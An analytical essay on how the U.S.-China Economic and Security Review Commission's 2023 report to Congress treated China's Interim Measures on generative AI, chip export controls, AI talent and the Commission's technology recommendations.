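# What the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's 2023 report said about China's generative AI rules

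## The Commission and the Chinese rules of August 2023

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC, or the Commission) is an advisory body of the United States Congress. Congress created it in October 2000 to monitor, investigate and report on how trade and economic ties with China affect American national security. The Senate majority and minority leaders, the Speaker of the House and the House minority leader each choose three of its twelve members, for renewable terms of about two years. The Commission must send Congress a report by December 1 each year, with recommendations for Congress, the President or both. It can hold hearings and ask federal agencies for information, but it cannot make laws or regulations, and its recommendations are not binding.

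The same law lists eleven subjects that every annual report must discuss. Most concern trade, investment, weapons and the Chinese military. One is how China's restrictions on speech and access to information affect its relations with the United States, so a Chinese regulation on what chatbots may generate is within the Commission's mandate.

The Commission held seven public hearings for the 2023 report and heard 67 expert witnesses. None of the hearings had artificial intelligence in its title. The closest in subject, on defense technologies and export controls, took place on April 13, 2023, two days after China's internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI (models that produce text, images, audio or video). Commissioners also travelled to Belgium, Germany and Lithuania and received briefings, some classified. In the letter that opens the summary volume, the U.S.-China Economic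 and Security Review Commission's *2023 Report to Congress* (2023), Chairman Carolyn Bartholomew and Vice Chairman Alex Wong wrote that all twelve members had voted for the report, which contained 30 recommendations and was current as of October 6. They sent it to Congress on November 14.

By that October date, the final Chinese rules had been public for almost three months and in force for more than seven weeks. Yet the AI part of the report's technology section, *Weapons Technology and Export Controls* (U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, 2023), has only one sentence on the control of AI language models. Readers need to know the rules to judge what that sentence leaves out.

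### What the Interim Measures require

The rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator that led the drafting, issued them in July 2023 with six other government bodies, including the ministries of science, industry and public security. They took effect on August 15. All 24 articles appear in *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), the online archive AGORA's copy of an unofficial English translation by the site China Law Translate.

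Under Article 2, the Interim Measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer a content-producing service to the public in mainland China. A firm that offers its model through a programming interface, for other firms to build on, also counts as a provider. Companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public are exempt. The rules therefore don't cover laboratory research, a bank's internal assistant or, on the plain wording, any system the armed forces use only internally. News, film and artistic work may also come under separate state rules.

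Article 4 contains the political duty. Providers and users must uphold the "core socialist values", the Chinese Communist Party's official list of twelve: prosperity, democracy, civility and harmony for the nation; freedom, equality, justice and the rule of law for society; patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendliness for the individual. As a specification for an engineer this is close to useless. A chatbot that explained "democracy" and "freedom" the way a Western textbook does would hardly satisfy the CAC, since the words carry the meaning the Party gives them. The bans that follow in the same article are more concrete. They cover content that

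- incites subversion of state power or the overthrow of the socialist system;
- endangers national security and interests, or harms the nation's image;
- incites separatism, or undermines national unity and social stability;
- promotes terrorism, extremism, ethnic hatred or ethnic discrimination;
- is violent, obscene, or "fake and harmful".

Several of these have counterparts in other countries' laws. "Harming the nation's image" is much wider, and the Interim Measures do not define it.

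The rest of Article 4 would be familiar to EU regulators. Providers must take steps to prevent discrimination in training data and algorithms, respect intellectual property and trade secrets, avoid harming other people's privacy or reputation, and work to make their services more transparent and their output more accurate.

Article 7 requires providers to use training data and foundation models from lawful sources. The data must not infringe intellectual property rights, and providers need consent or another legal basis to use personal information. They must also take "effective measures" to improve the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of the data. If people annotate the data by hand, Article 8 also requires providers to write annotation rules, spot-check the annotations and train the annotators.

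Once the service is running, the provider is responsible for its output as a producer of online content. It must label generated images and video under an earlier regulation on "deep synthesis", the official Chinese term for deepfakes. If the provider discovers illegal content, Article 14 requires it to stop generating and transmitting the content, remove it, correct the model (by further training, for example) and report the matter to the authorities. If it finds a user doing something illegal with the service, it must act against the user, keep the records and report that too.

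Article 17 requires any service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to undergo a security assessment, and its provider must file its algorithms with the state. The filing system was created by a regulation on recommendation algorithms that took effect in 2022. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment explains in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023) that developers submit a security self-assessment and information on how they train and deploy an algorithm, including the datasets. The government then publishes a shortened version of the filing. Some companies had to make more than five filings for one app.

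Under Article 20, if a service from abroad reaches the mainland public and breaks Chinese law or the Interim Measures, the CAC tells "relevant organs" to take technical and other measures against it. The most obvious measure is blocking, though the article does not use the word.

### What changed between April and July

The CAC had published its first version of the rules on April 11 and, according to Sun and Zeng's *Unveiling China’s Generative AI Regulation*, took comments until May 10. Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) translated that draft for Stanford's DigiChina project as *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. Cai Peng of the law firm Zhong Lun set the Chinese wording of both versions side by side in a table, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》对比稿* (2023), matching each draft article to its successor.

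| Point | April draft | Final text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research and internal use | No stated exemption (Art. 2) | Exempt if there is no service to the public (Art. 2) |
| Political content | Output must "reflect" core socialist values and not upset economic or social order (Art. 4) | Providers and users must uphold the values; new bans on harming the nation's image and social stability (Art. 4) |
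| Accuracy of output | Must be "true and accurate" (Art. 4) | Effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability (Art. 4) |
| Quality of training data | Provider must be able to ensure it (Art. 7) | Effective measures to improve it (Art. 7) |
| Security assessment and filing | Every public service, before launch (Art. 6) | Services able to shape opinion or mobilize people (Art. 17) |
| Users' real names | Required (Art. 9) | Not mentioned; a service agreement instead (Art. 9) |
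| Profiling of users from their input | Banned (Art. 11) | Not mentioned (Art. 11) |
| Forbidden output | Filter it, and retrain within three months (Art. 15) | Stop it, remove it, correct the model and report; no deadline (Art. 14) |
| Misuse by users | Suspend or end service, even for breaches of "social virtue" (Art. 19) | Graded steps against illegal use; keep records and report (Art. 14) |
| Services from abroad | No article | Technical measures against them (Art. 20) |
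| Fine under the rules themselves | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (Art. 20) | None (Art. 21) |

The draft's duties on data and accuracy would have been the hardest for developers to meet. Nobody can guarantee the truth of text scraped from millions of websites, and language models generate false statements. Sheehan called the draft's accuracy standard "potentially insurmountable" for chatbots, and described an unusually lively debate among Chinese scholars, companies and officials over how to keep control of content without crushing a young industry. For both data and accuracy, the final text required developers to make an effort rather than guarantee results. The Asia Society's *China’s Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* gives a similar reason for the removal of the three-month deadline, which would have forced firms to retrain models outside their normal development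 cycle, at some expense.

The government presented the change as policy. The new Article 3 gives development and security equal weight and provides for "tolerant and cautious" supervision, graded by type of service. *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, an official question-and-answer text available from the Fushun municipal government, traces the rules to Xi Jinping's instruction to the Party's Politburo to value the development of general-purpose AI, foster innovation and guard against risk. Cai also reads the final version as a sign of state encouragement.

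The softening was limited, however. The drafters removed the sentence that made providers responsible for the legitimacy of their training data, as the Library of Congress' *China*, a legal note from July 2023, reports. But the final Article 7 still begins with a duty to use data from lawful sources, so a company that scrapes copyrighted books faces much the same legal risk as before. The drafters also dropped the real-name rule from this text, but the deep synthesis regulation, which covers synthetic text as well as images and video, still requires users to register under their real names.

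The fine's upper limit was worth about $13,920, by the Library of Congress's conversion, which is trivial for Baidu or Alibaba. An order to suspend its chatbot would hurt such a company, and regulators kept the power to issue one, though they gave up the draft's option of ordering a permanent shutdown. Under Article 21, regulators first apply the penalties in the laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. Only where those laws set no penalty do they turn to the milder steps of warnings, public criticism and orders to correct.

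In the DigiChina translation, the draft covered "the research, development, and use" of generative AI products as well as public services, which would have put every generative AI laboratory in the country under the CAC. The Chinese sentence can also be read as covering only those who develop or use such products to serve the public. On that reading, the final text's exemption for research clarified the draft's scope rather than narrowing it, though the certainty was still useful to developers. The Asia Society's paper also calls the exemption a clarification.

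Secondary sources can mislead on two points. The Asia Society's paper says the final text includes a duty to release information that affects users' trust and choices, but that phrase comes from Article 17 of the draft. Article 19 of the final text, which replaced it, requires providers to explain their data and algorithms to inspectors and requires the inspectors to keep what they learn confidential. In the Chinese text, the list of forbidden grounds of discrimination gained "health" and lost "race" between April and July, but China Law Translate's English version of the final text still includes race.

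The changes gave developers most of what they needed but left the core political restrictions in place, so chatbots still could not discuss Chinese politics freely. The CAC dropped the vague ban on content that might upset the economic or social order. It also changed "false information" to "fake and harmful information", so a model that gets a harmless date wrong does not break the rule. But it added harm to the nation's image and to social stability to the list of banned content, extended the article to users, and introduced the duty to report them.

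### A chatbot on its way to the Chinese public

Suppose a start-up in Beijing builds a language model in early 2023 and wants to open it to everyone in China as a chatbot.

The start-up is exempt while only its own staff use the model. The exemption does not help it much, because the training-data duties apply as soon as it becomes a provider, and by then the model is already trained. It therefore has to follow the data rules from the start. It has to record where its text came from, leave out pirated material, and find a legal basis for using personal information. It also writes a manual for its annotators and checks samples of their work.

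The Interim Measures contain no list of forbidden phrases, so companies have to work one out themselves. By 2024, according to The Decoder's *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values*, they had to remove problematic information from their training data and maintain databases of thousands of sensitive keywords, updated weekly.

A chatbot that answers anyone's questions on any subject is hard to exclude from Article 17's phrase about public opinion, so the start-up must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm before launch. The article doesn't mention approval or a license, but in practice the CAC decides who may launch. BNN Bloomberg (2023) reported at the end of August that the regulator had given a handful of firms permission, including the search company Baidu, whose chatbot Ernie Bot was due to open to the public on August 31. KrASIA's *Baidu’s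 Ernie Bot among eight Chinese LLM products approved for public launch* counted eight products in this first batch, five from Beijing and three from Shanghai. The approvals came five weeks before the Commission closed its text.

Officials also put questions to the model itself. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that the CAC had made ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot, 01.AI and others take part in a mandatory review of their models. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* excerpts the story. *Communist AI?* (Davies 2024) draws on the same story and reports that the test questions include politically sensitive topics and Xi himself. The Decoder's account also comes from that story, so the evidence is one newspaper's reporting, based on people involved. It describes practice almost a year after the rules took effect, and a company that applied in August 2023 may have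 had an easier time.

Suppose the start-up passes and opens its chatbot, and a user asks whether Xi Jinping is a good leader. The Interim Measures don't require the model to answer or to praise anyone, so it can lawfully refuse, and presumably it can also give a bland biography. Weighing Xi's failures against his achievements is dangerous, because an official could call the answer harmful to the nation's image or to social stability, and the company would have no definition to argue from. The safe course is to refuse or to flatter. The Asia Business Daily's *What Are President Xi Jinping's Achievements?* reports that ByteDance's chatbot Doubao flattered him when researchers at Fudan University put hard questions about core socialist values to a range of models. It listed Xi's achievements at length and called him an "undisputed great leader". Doubao had the highest compliance rate in the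 study, at 66.4 percent, and OpenAI's GPT-4o had the lowest, at 7.1 percent. The Fudan test is not the CAC's, but it suggests that even a company with every reason to comply could not make its model do so reliably.

Suppose the start-up's model gives the critical answer. If the company treats this as illegal content, it must block the answer, correct the model so that it does not give the answer again, and report the incident to the authorities. It must also report the user if asking the question was an "illegal activity", but the Interim Measures give no guidance on what counts as one. If the company does nothing and the other laws set no penalty, regulators can warn it and order it to correct the fault within a set time. If it refuses, or the case is serious, they can suspend the chatbot.

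## What the report says about political control of AI

On page 465, in a paragraph about Chinese investment in AI, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission wrote that regulators and Party committees (Communist Party bodies inside companies) "closely monitor applications of AI". It said they do this to reduce the risk that someone uses a commercial product such as a language model to challenge the Party's control.

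Endnote 260 cites one source for this, Chang Che's New York Times article "China Says Chatbots Must Toe the Party Line", published on April 24, 2023. The article appeared thirteen days after the CAC published its draft and more than two weeks before the comment period closed.

Che wrote that the rules were not final, that analysts expected changes after talks with Chinese technology companies, and that regulators might enforce the rules leniently to avoid undermining the industry. The changes came in July, but page 465 includes neither them nor Che's caveats. The AI part of the section (pages 464 to 473) doesn't mention the draft or the Interim Measures that replaced it, so members of Congress would not learn from it that the CAC had relaxed the duties on accuracy and training data.

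The Commission had time to update the passage after the Interim Measures took effect on August 15, because page 469 of the report cites an August 24 article on how the Chinese military could use tools like ChatGPT. The Commission was also willing to name Chinese regulations, since a footnote on the same page cites the securities regulator's February 2023 Trial Measures on overseas listings.

The report most likely doesn't discuss how companies label images because the section is about weapons, in a chapter on submarines and missiles. Its sentence on the rules is still broadly right, since the July revision kept the political bans, but it is too general to show what the rules require.

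Che's article does support the claim about regulators. One of China's earliest answers to ChatGPT was ChatYuan, a mobile app that the engineer Xu Liang released in early February 2023. It had more than 10,000 downloads in its first hour. The media soon reported that it gave a bleak account of the Chinese economy and called Russia's war in Ukraine a "war of aggression", and the authorities shut it down within days. Xu began filtering keywords, hiring more reviewers and training a second model to detect "incorrect viewpoints". The app was still offline in late April. The shutdown came about two months before the CAC's draft, so officials could close a chatbot without rules specific to generative AI.

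The Commission's wording, about people using AI to challenge the Party, misses the problem that a chatbot's answers can depart from the official line without anyone trying to make them, as ChatYuan's did. Sheehan, the Carnegie Endowment expert, told Che that chatbots' unpredictability conflicts with the Party's obsession with managing online speech. This problem is a large part of why the Interim Measures place most of their duties on the company that runs the model rather than on the user.

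The Commission also left out the part of the article most relevant to competition. Sheehan said that generative AI had created a conflict between two of the Party's top goals, controlling information and leading the world in AI. Che added that the draft demanded more technical control over chatbots than Chinese companies had achieved. In its AI pages, the Commission lists chips, data and talent as obstacles to China's progress, but doesn't discuss whether censorship is one. It might have had good reason to leave censorship out, because Che also noted that Chinese internet companies had flourished under censorship despite Western predictions.

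### Party committees in AI companies

Half of the sentence on page 465 is unsupported by its only source, because Che never mentioned Party committees. That half comes from the Commission's surrounding argument. The Commission argued that Chinese AI companies may not formally belong to the state, but the Party has influential committees in many of them. It said these committees allow "close CCP control of AI development", keep technology companies subordinate to the state and ensure that AI develops in line with the Party's interests. According to the Commission, the Party then uses its control over private companies to promote AI for the state and the military.

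A footnote gives the committees three functions:

- overseeing appointments and management decisions;
- coordinating political and ideological education;
- monitoring employees' behavior, for instance to report corruption.

Only the oversight of appointments and decisions could plausibly affect what a laboratory builds, because a committee with a say in who becomes chief scientist or which projects get money has influence over research. But the footnote describes monitoring of staff, not products, so it does not fill the gap left by Che's article.

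The footnote was not written with AI in mind either. The Commission credits it to Tamar Groswald Ozery, a Harvard legal scholar who testified at a March 2021 hearing, *U.S. Investment in China's Capital Markets and Military-Industrial Complex*. Groswald Ozery's panel covered the state's role in stock, debt, venture capital and private equity markets. The footnote is almost identical to a passage on page 226 of the Commission's earlier work on the subject, *The Chinese Government's Evolving Control of the Nonstate Sector* (2021).

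The Commission also cites that 2021 study for its claim of close control over AI development. The study has plenty of evidence that the Party can intervene in companies. Any firm with at least three Party members must have a Party committee. Between 2015 and 2018, nearly 90 percent of state-owned enterprises amended their charters to raise the committee's standing. Almost 6 percent of nonstate firms did the same, though they had no obligation to. The AI companies the Commission discusses in 2023 are mostly nonstate.

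The study's most relevant case involves a state shareholding rather than a Party committee. In April 2021, during a government campaign to check the influence of technology companies, a state-backed fund paid $308,770 for one percent of a ByteDance subsidiary in China. The shareholding gave an official from the CAC, the internet regulator, a seat on the subsidiary's board. ByteDance later made the chatbot Doubao.

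Money may explain how the state steers AI better than committees do. The 2021 study describes "government guidance funds", which are state-sponsored investment funds that usually focus on one strategic sector, such as semiconductors or AI. Their combined fundraising targets rose from less than $100 billion at the end of 2014 to about $1.7 trillion in June 2020, although not every fund met its target.

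In 2021 the Commission was also more cautious about what outsiders can know. It said it can be "impossible to identify" how much influence the Party exercises, and that the government often has more power to direct companies than knowledge of what they are doing. It recommended that Congress require publicly traded American companies with facilities in China to report each year whether they had Party committees and which decisions those committees took part in, which suggests that this information was hard to find. The 2023 report's paragraph on AI leaves out this caution and says the committees were "ensuring" that the technology served the Party.

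Endnote 259 also cites a Wall Street Journal article, "China Favors Chips, AI Executives over Internet Tycoons at Top Political Meetings". Political favor for AI executives is consistent with the Commission's description of a state that rewards useful companies, but it is not evidence of what a Party committee does inside a company.

### Control for state and military use

The Commission cites two sources in endnote 261 for its claim that the Party uses its control to promote AI for the state and the military. One is a 2022 Reuters article, "China Uses AI Software to Improve Its Surveillance Capabilities", whose title suggests that it covers state use rather than military use. The other is by the Oxford political scientist Jérôme Doyon, whose name the endnote misspells as "Dyon".

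In *Influence without Ownership*, Doyon (2021) reported that over 92 percent of China's 500 largest private companies had Party cells, but only 48.3 percent of the private businesses in an official survey did, largely because small firms often lack the three members a cell needs. Doyon also found that the cells had "so far mainly played a secondary role", recruiting members, holding study sessions, looking after workers' welfare and organizing training and social events. Doyon did not write about AI or the armed forces.

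Doyon expected the Party's role in private companies to grow. After the Party issued new guidelines in September 2020, a senior official of the national business federation called for Party cells to approve appointments before the board of directors learned of them, and for companies to set up internal audits under Party leadership. Such guidelines legally bind a private company only if it writes them into its charter. If many AI companies did so, the Commission's description would be much more accurate. Yet in August 2023, two months before the Commission finalized its text, Doyon (2023), in *Chinese Communist Party branches out into private businesses*, still judged the Party's role in private companies "less obvious" than in state-owned ones.

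Later studies support the Commission's general point. *Fused Together* (2024), from the American research organization CNA, finds that the Party has become much more able to monitor and influence private companies' decisions since Xi took power in 2012. It attributes this to subsidies, government contracts and state investment as well as to Party cells. *The Chinese Communist Party's influence over businesses* (2025), from the Swedish defense research agency FOI, similarly finds that changes that first targeted state-owned enterprises have increasingly affected private ones. Both studies cover Chinese business in general, so they make Party control of AI companies more plausible but don't show how the Party uses that control.

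The report's next pages give stronger evidence on military use than endnote 261 does. The Commission reports that most of the military's suppliers of AI equipment are nonstate technology firms founded after 2010. It also says that SenseTime, a facial recognition company, took state capital and trained its models on face scans from the surveillance of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. This evidence shows that private companies work for the state and the military, but not that Party committees made them do it. Most companies would take such work for a large contract alone.

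The word "Instead" at the start of the Commission's sentence on state and military use is also misleading. It implies that the Party, wary of commercial language models, supported state and military AI in their place, but the final rules encouraged commercial use as well. On August 11, when the Commission still had eight weeks to take this into account, ICAS's *TnT Dispatch 8.11.2023* (2023), a newsletter from a Washington think tank, reported that the Interim Measures would encourage creative uses of generative AI "across all sectors and industries".

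### Other references to AI rules and socialist values

The table shows where six search terms occur on pages 29–36, 175–182, 436–442 and 461–473 and in most of the endnotes on pages 502–513. These pages come from three of the eleven sections in the Commission's *2023 Annual Report to Congress*. The table does not cover the other eight, which include sections on propaganda, foreign affairs and Europe, so it may miss mentions of China's generative AI rules.

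| Term | Pages | Subject |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Generative" | None | |
| "Interim Measures" | None | |
| "Chatbot" | 509 | Headline of Che's article |
| "Language model" or "LLM" | 465, 469, 470, 512 | Party control (465); military uses, recruitment and American companies' ties with China (469–470); headline of a cited article (512) |
| "Algorithm" | 466, 467, 469, 470 | Military data and mapping; what language models could write; Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology |
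| "Core socialist values" | 35 | Pledge by electric-car makers |

These pages mention algorithms but do not discuss the state's filing system, the security assessment, the labels on generated images or the CAC's decisions on which chatbots could launch.

The report's opening section, *U.S.-China Bilateral and China's External Economic and Trade Relations*, mentions the "core socialist values" in connection with electric cars. In July 2023, China's electric-car industry pledged to avoid a price war and to promote the values, and Tesla was the only foreign carmaker to sign. These pages do not mention that the Interim Measures, issued the same month, required every public chatbot in China to uphold those values.

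The Commission's only other remark about regulation in its AI pages is on page 466, where it credits the growth of private military AI companies partly to a "regulatory regime that limits data privacy" and mobilizes mass data collection. This describes the state's surveillance systems well, as SenseTime's face scans show, but it fits public chatbots less well because the Interim Measures limit the use of personal information.

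Chapter 2, Section 1, *Rule by Law*, has two passages that help explain the Interim Measures without naming them. In one, on page 178, the Commission observes that Chinese laws are often deliberately vague, which leaves government agencies to supply the authoritative details through regulations. Even the agency's regulation on generative AI is vague. For example, it bans harming the nation's image without defining what that means.

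The other passage is a key finding on page 176, in which the Commission accuses the Party of spreading "techno-authoritarianism" abroad. According to the Commission, China encourages developing countries to buy its surveillance technology and use it to normalize censorship and a lack of privacy. The Party-state can also compel Chinese companies to hand over data they collect on foreign citizens. The finding concerns surveillance equipment, though Congress could reasonably worry that Chinese chatbots will spread censorship abroad in the same way. The Interim Measures would not be the legal means for this, because they do not require a Chinese company that offers a chatbot only to users in Kenya to make it uphold socialist values.

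## What the report concludes about competition and US policy

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission judged the AI competition mainly by how it could affect the military balance. In the technology section, it warned that a decisive Chinese lead in AI, combined with gains in undersea warfare and space, could dramatically alter the balance of power in Asia and worldwide. It thought the American military was ahead in several uses of AI, including in the air, but that the Chinese military was catching up in computer vision (software that interprets images and video) and autonomous underwater vehicles. By 2019 China had 159 projects on such vehicles at more than 40 universities, though the largest vehicles had batteries that lasted only 24 hours and software that could not yet identify undersea targets reliably.

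The Commission concluded that the United States needs to manage access to the components that AI requires, turn commercial AI into military power, and stop depending on Chinese raw materials for making chips. It said China is short of advanced chips, training data for combat, and engineers who stay in the country.

Money is not among these obstacles. The Commission wrote that Chinese government spending on AI would grow by 27 percent a year, to $27 billion by 2026. Its source is a trade article on a forecast by the market research company IDC, and the article's headline mentions China's AI spending but not the government. Gregory Allen (2023) was more careful in *China's Pursuit of Defense Technologies*. Allen, who had worked on AI strategy at the Pentagon before joining a Washington think tank, testified to the Commission in April 2023 that China does not publish the total but that it was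 clearly in the tens of billions of dollars.

### Chips and American money

Developers train almost all AI models on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips originally designed for gaming. The Commission cited Allen's figure that two American companies, Nvidia and AMD, supplied 95 percent of China's GPU market in September 2022. According to Allen, Chinese buyers find it hard to switch from Nvidia because its chips come with their own software, CUDA, and customers who change suppliers have to solve many difficult programming problems again. The Chinese military also relied on American designs. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) identified 97 AI chips in the military's public purchase records, and American companies had designed nearly all of them.

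On October 7, 2022, the US Commerce Department used this dependence against China. It began requiring a license to sell China the most powerful AI chips or the machines for making advanced chips, and for Americans to help Chinese factories make advanced chips. The rules also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology. They were meant to hold Chinese chipmaking at its existing level, while earlier controls were informally meant to keep it two generations behind.

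The Commission gave two different impressions of how well the export controls on chips were working. On page 468 it described traders in Shenzhen who sold Nvidia's banned A100 chip for $17,700, about $7,000 above the suggested price, but predicted that such smuggling would probably not last as governments tightened the rules. Ten pages later it was much less confident. SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker, was mass-producing a processor for a new Huawei phone that was more advanced than the controls were meant to allow. The semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel pointed out that most of the machines for making such chips can also plausibly make much older ones, so a factory can buy them by saying they are for an old production line. The Commerce Department checked how buyers used the goods for only 1,030, or 2.5 percent, of the 41,446 export licenses it issued for all countries in fiscal year 2021. iFlytek,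 a voice recognition company on the department's blacklist, reportedly got around the ban on buying advanced chips by renting time on cloud servers that contained them.

The report's later pages are a better guide to how far behind Chinese chips are. The report says on page 468 that they are "a full three generations" behind, but its source is a newspaper article from February 2023, about half a year before the Huawei phone. A phone processor is not a chip for training AI models, but it shows what the factory can make.

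American investors had also helped the companies that the controls were meant to hold back. Sequoia Capital China, then affiliated with the Silicon Valley firm Sequoia Capital, was an early investor in Eversec, which later supplied the Chinese military with an AI system for detecting cyber threats. In 2020 Goldman Sachs invested in 4Paradigm, a large AI company, months after it won contracts for military software. Goldman stopped sponsoring 4Paradigm's stock market listing in April 2023, a month after the Commerce Department blacklisted the company. CSET identified 273 suppliers of AI equipment to the Chinese military, of which only 22 were under American export controls or sanctions in 2021.

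### Data and engineers

On pages 466 and 467, the Commission argued that Chinese regulation helps AI companies because weak privacy rules and mass surveillance supply them with data. Its main example is SenseTime, whose work in Xinjiang gave it hundreds of thousands of face scans. Better models then made the company more useful to the government. According to the Commission, two-thirds of the investors who bought shares when SenseTime went public were state-backed. The Commission added that researchers at Chinese institutions wrote more than a third of all computer vision publications.

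This is good evidence that surveillance helped China become strong in facial recognition. It is much weaker evidence of a military advantage, as Allen had told the Commission. Training data has to resemble the conditions in which a system will work, and it usually helps with only one task. Labelled satellite pictures help to build software to analyse them, but they cannot train a missile's guidance computer. Allen concluded that for precision targeting or autonomous drones China "may have no data advantage whatsoever compared with the United States".

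The Commission quoted this warning on page 470 and cited the same page of Allen's testimony for its earlier claim that surveillance supplies "vast datasets". The two claims are compatible if, as Allen argued, surveillance helps the military indirectly. Officials learned to run large AI programs, while companies gained revenue, talent and contacts in the security services. This explanation fits the Commission's example of StarSee, which makes mapping software that can identify foreign weapons and track American naval vessels as far away as the California coast. Engineers with computer vision experience would be useful for that work, while face scans from Xinjiang would be of little use.

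The Commission went further than Allen by presenting the lack of combat data as a particular constraint on China, because China rarely fights abroad. Allen thought both countries were short of combat data and engineers. The American military has fought more often, which may give it more data.

The Commission's figures on engineers come from *China’s AI Talent Base Is Growing, and then Leaving* (2019), by the Chicago think tank MacroPolo. The Commission reported that MacroPolo had surveyed 2,800 elite Chinese AI engineers, that about three-quarters of them lived outside China, and that 85 percent of those had gone to the United States, which would be nearly two-thirds of the whole group. However, MIT Technology Review's *China’s path to AI domination has a problem* describes the work as an analysis of who wrote the papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The figures therefore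 cover researchers good enough to publish there, not China's engineers in general.

The Commission also used only half of MacroPolo's title, leaving out the growth in China's AI talent. MIT Technology Review reported that the number of Chinese AI researchers had grown tenfold in a decade. Even if three-quarters of them left, China would still have two and a half times as many as it had ten years earlier.

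The figures were four years old when the Commission published them, and the trend has since moved in China's favor. At NeurIPS in 2025, half of the researchers who presented work had begun their careers in China, up from 29 percent in 2019, according to figures from The Economist in City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*. The figures don't show how many still live there. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the United States was keeping the top Chinese researchers it already had, but it also saw signs, in limited data, that a growing number of talented researchers were staying in China from the start. If so, the loss of engineers holds China back less than the Commission thought.

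### Language models

In a short passage on pages 469 and 470, the Commission expected large language models to interest the Chinese military because they could analyze data quickly, write advanced algorithms and produce disinformation. It cited Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How China's PLA Could Use Tech Like ChatGPT* for these uses. The article's full headline continues "And What Could Hold It Back", and it opens by saying that political, economic and scientific obstacles stand in the way, some of which American developers also face. The Commission's passage doesn't mention these obstacles.

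The Chinese military was interested in generative AI, and so was the US military. *China's ChatGPT War*, from the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, notes that Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall had asked his scientific advisers to look at tools like ChatGPT. Later work by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research organization, supports two of the three uses. It describes how language models could help the Chinese military combine intelligence from different sources, and cites Chinese military researchers on using generative AI for influence campaigns. This shows what the researchers thought was possible, but not that the military had put any of it into service.

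Most of the passage is about American laboratories in China. CSET found that a tenth of the AI laboratories run by Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft were there in 2020. Microsoft has its largest research base outside the United States in China, and it also had exclusive access to the code behind OpenAI's language model GPT-3. The Commission concluded that these ties create a risk of "continued technology transfers in the most strategic areas of AI research".

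The risk is plausible, but the passage gives no case of language model technology reaching China through one of these laboratories. It shows that Microsoft had researchers in Beijing and access to GPT-3, but not that those researchers had access to the model. The example was also out of date, since OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023. The Commission cited warnings by American officials about theft by hackers, which is a more direct route.

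The Commission also claimed that Chinese firms had "aggressively recruited" foreign scientists to work on language models. The endnote cites only one article on recruitment, and its headline is about chip talent. The passage explains why the Chinese military might want language models, but it doesn't discuss how good China's models were. It also doesn't name any of them, although Baidu's Ernie Bot was already open to the public by then.

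### The four recommendations

The technology section makes four recommendations to Congress, numbers 18 to 21 in the full list. The law firm Morgan Lewis wrote in *US-China Economic and Security Review Commission Releases Annual Report for 2023* (2023) that the Commission's recommendations track the Biden administration's focus on export controls, investment, trade and supply chains.

The Commission's 18th recommendation is that Congress hold hearings on a single export licensing system. The State Department licenses weapons, and the Commerce Department licenses dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. China's policy of military-civil fusion, which puts civilian technology to military use and vice versa, makes this division awkward. For example, the drone maker DJI had 76 percent of the world market for commercial drones, and the Chinese military reportedly used one of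 its small ground robots in training for urban warfare. The Commission wanted Congress to consider whether a single system would be better at catching buyers who hide behind opaque ownership, what it would cost industry, and which part of the government should run it.

One system would not by itself add inspectors or improve records. Allen had proposed a more direct remedy, which was to give the Commerce Department's export control bureau another $44.6 million a year for technology, staff and secure offices. He reported that the bureau's analysts worked mainly with Google searches and Microsoft Excel, and that its main databases crashed routinely. The Commission did not request the extra money in any of its 30 recommendations.

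Recommendation 19 would widen the powers of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases of American companies for security risks. When a foreign investor takes a stake without gaining control, CFIUS can review the deal only if the company handles technology already under export control, certain infrastructure or Americans' personal data. A Chinese investor could therefore buy into a promising start-up whose technology is too new for any control list. The Commission wanted CFIUS to be able to review investments that could help a foreign country become self-sufficient in technology, or that could harm American competitiveness. These would include investments in any field that China's industrial plans prioritize, and AI comes first among the technologies in its five-year plan for 2021 to 2025. But Emily Kilcrease, an expert on investment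 screening, had told the Commission that CFIUS lacked the capacity to make full use of its existing powers.

This would not affect Sequoia or Goldman Sachs, which invested American money in China. President Biden had taken a first step toward restricting such investment in August 2023, with an order covering Chinese chips, quantum technology and AI. For AI, the proposed ban covered only software designed exclusively for military, intelligence or mass surveillance use, so it could miss companies that sell to both the military and banks. The Commission set out the arguments for and against broader screening but made no recommendation on it in this section. Elsewhere, recommendations 13 and 15 would require listed companies and banks to disclose more about their exposure to China.

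In Recommendation 20, the Commission asks Congress to create a "risk matrix" for judging the security threat from Chinese electronic products, and to consider tariffs and other trade measures against the risks identified. This is the second of the Commission's ten key recommendations, but the section says little about it. The section warns that China's industrial policy could deepen American dependence on Chinese components and give Beijing more power to apply economic pressure, which is the closest it comes to giving a reason. The Commission did not explain what the matrix would measure.

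The dispute over SMIC's chips helps explain recommendation 21, in which the Commission called for the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit office, to report within 180 days on whether the chip controls were stopping China from buying or making advanced semiconductors. The auditors would also examine how far allies and companies were cooperating and how China was getting around the rules, and they would update their findings every year. Assessing the policy before proposing changes to it was sensible, given how much the Commission's own experts disagreed.

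Trade lawyers writing on JD Supra expected stricter enforcement, fewer export licenses, and more scrutiny of Chinese investment in the United States if Congress and the administration accepted the proposals. The four proposals would do little for the Commission's other two tasks, since none would help the American military adopt commercial AI and the risk matrix covers finished electronics rather than raw materials.

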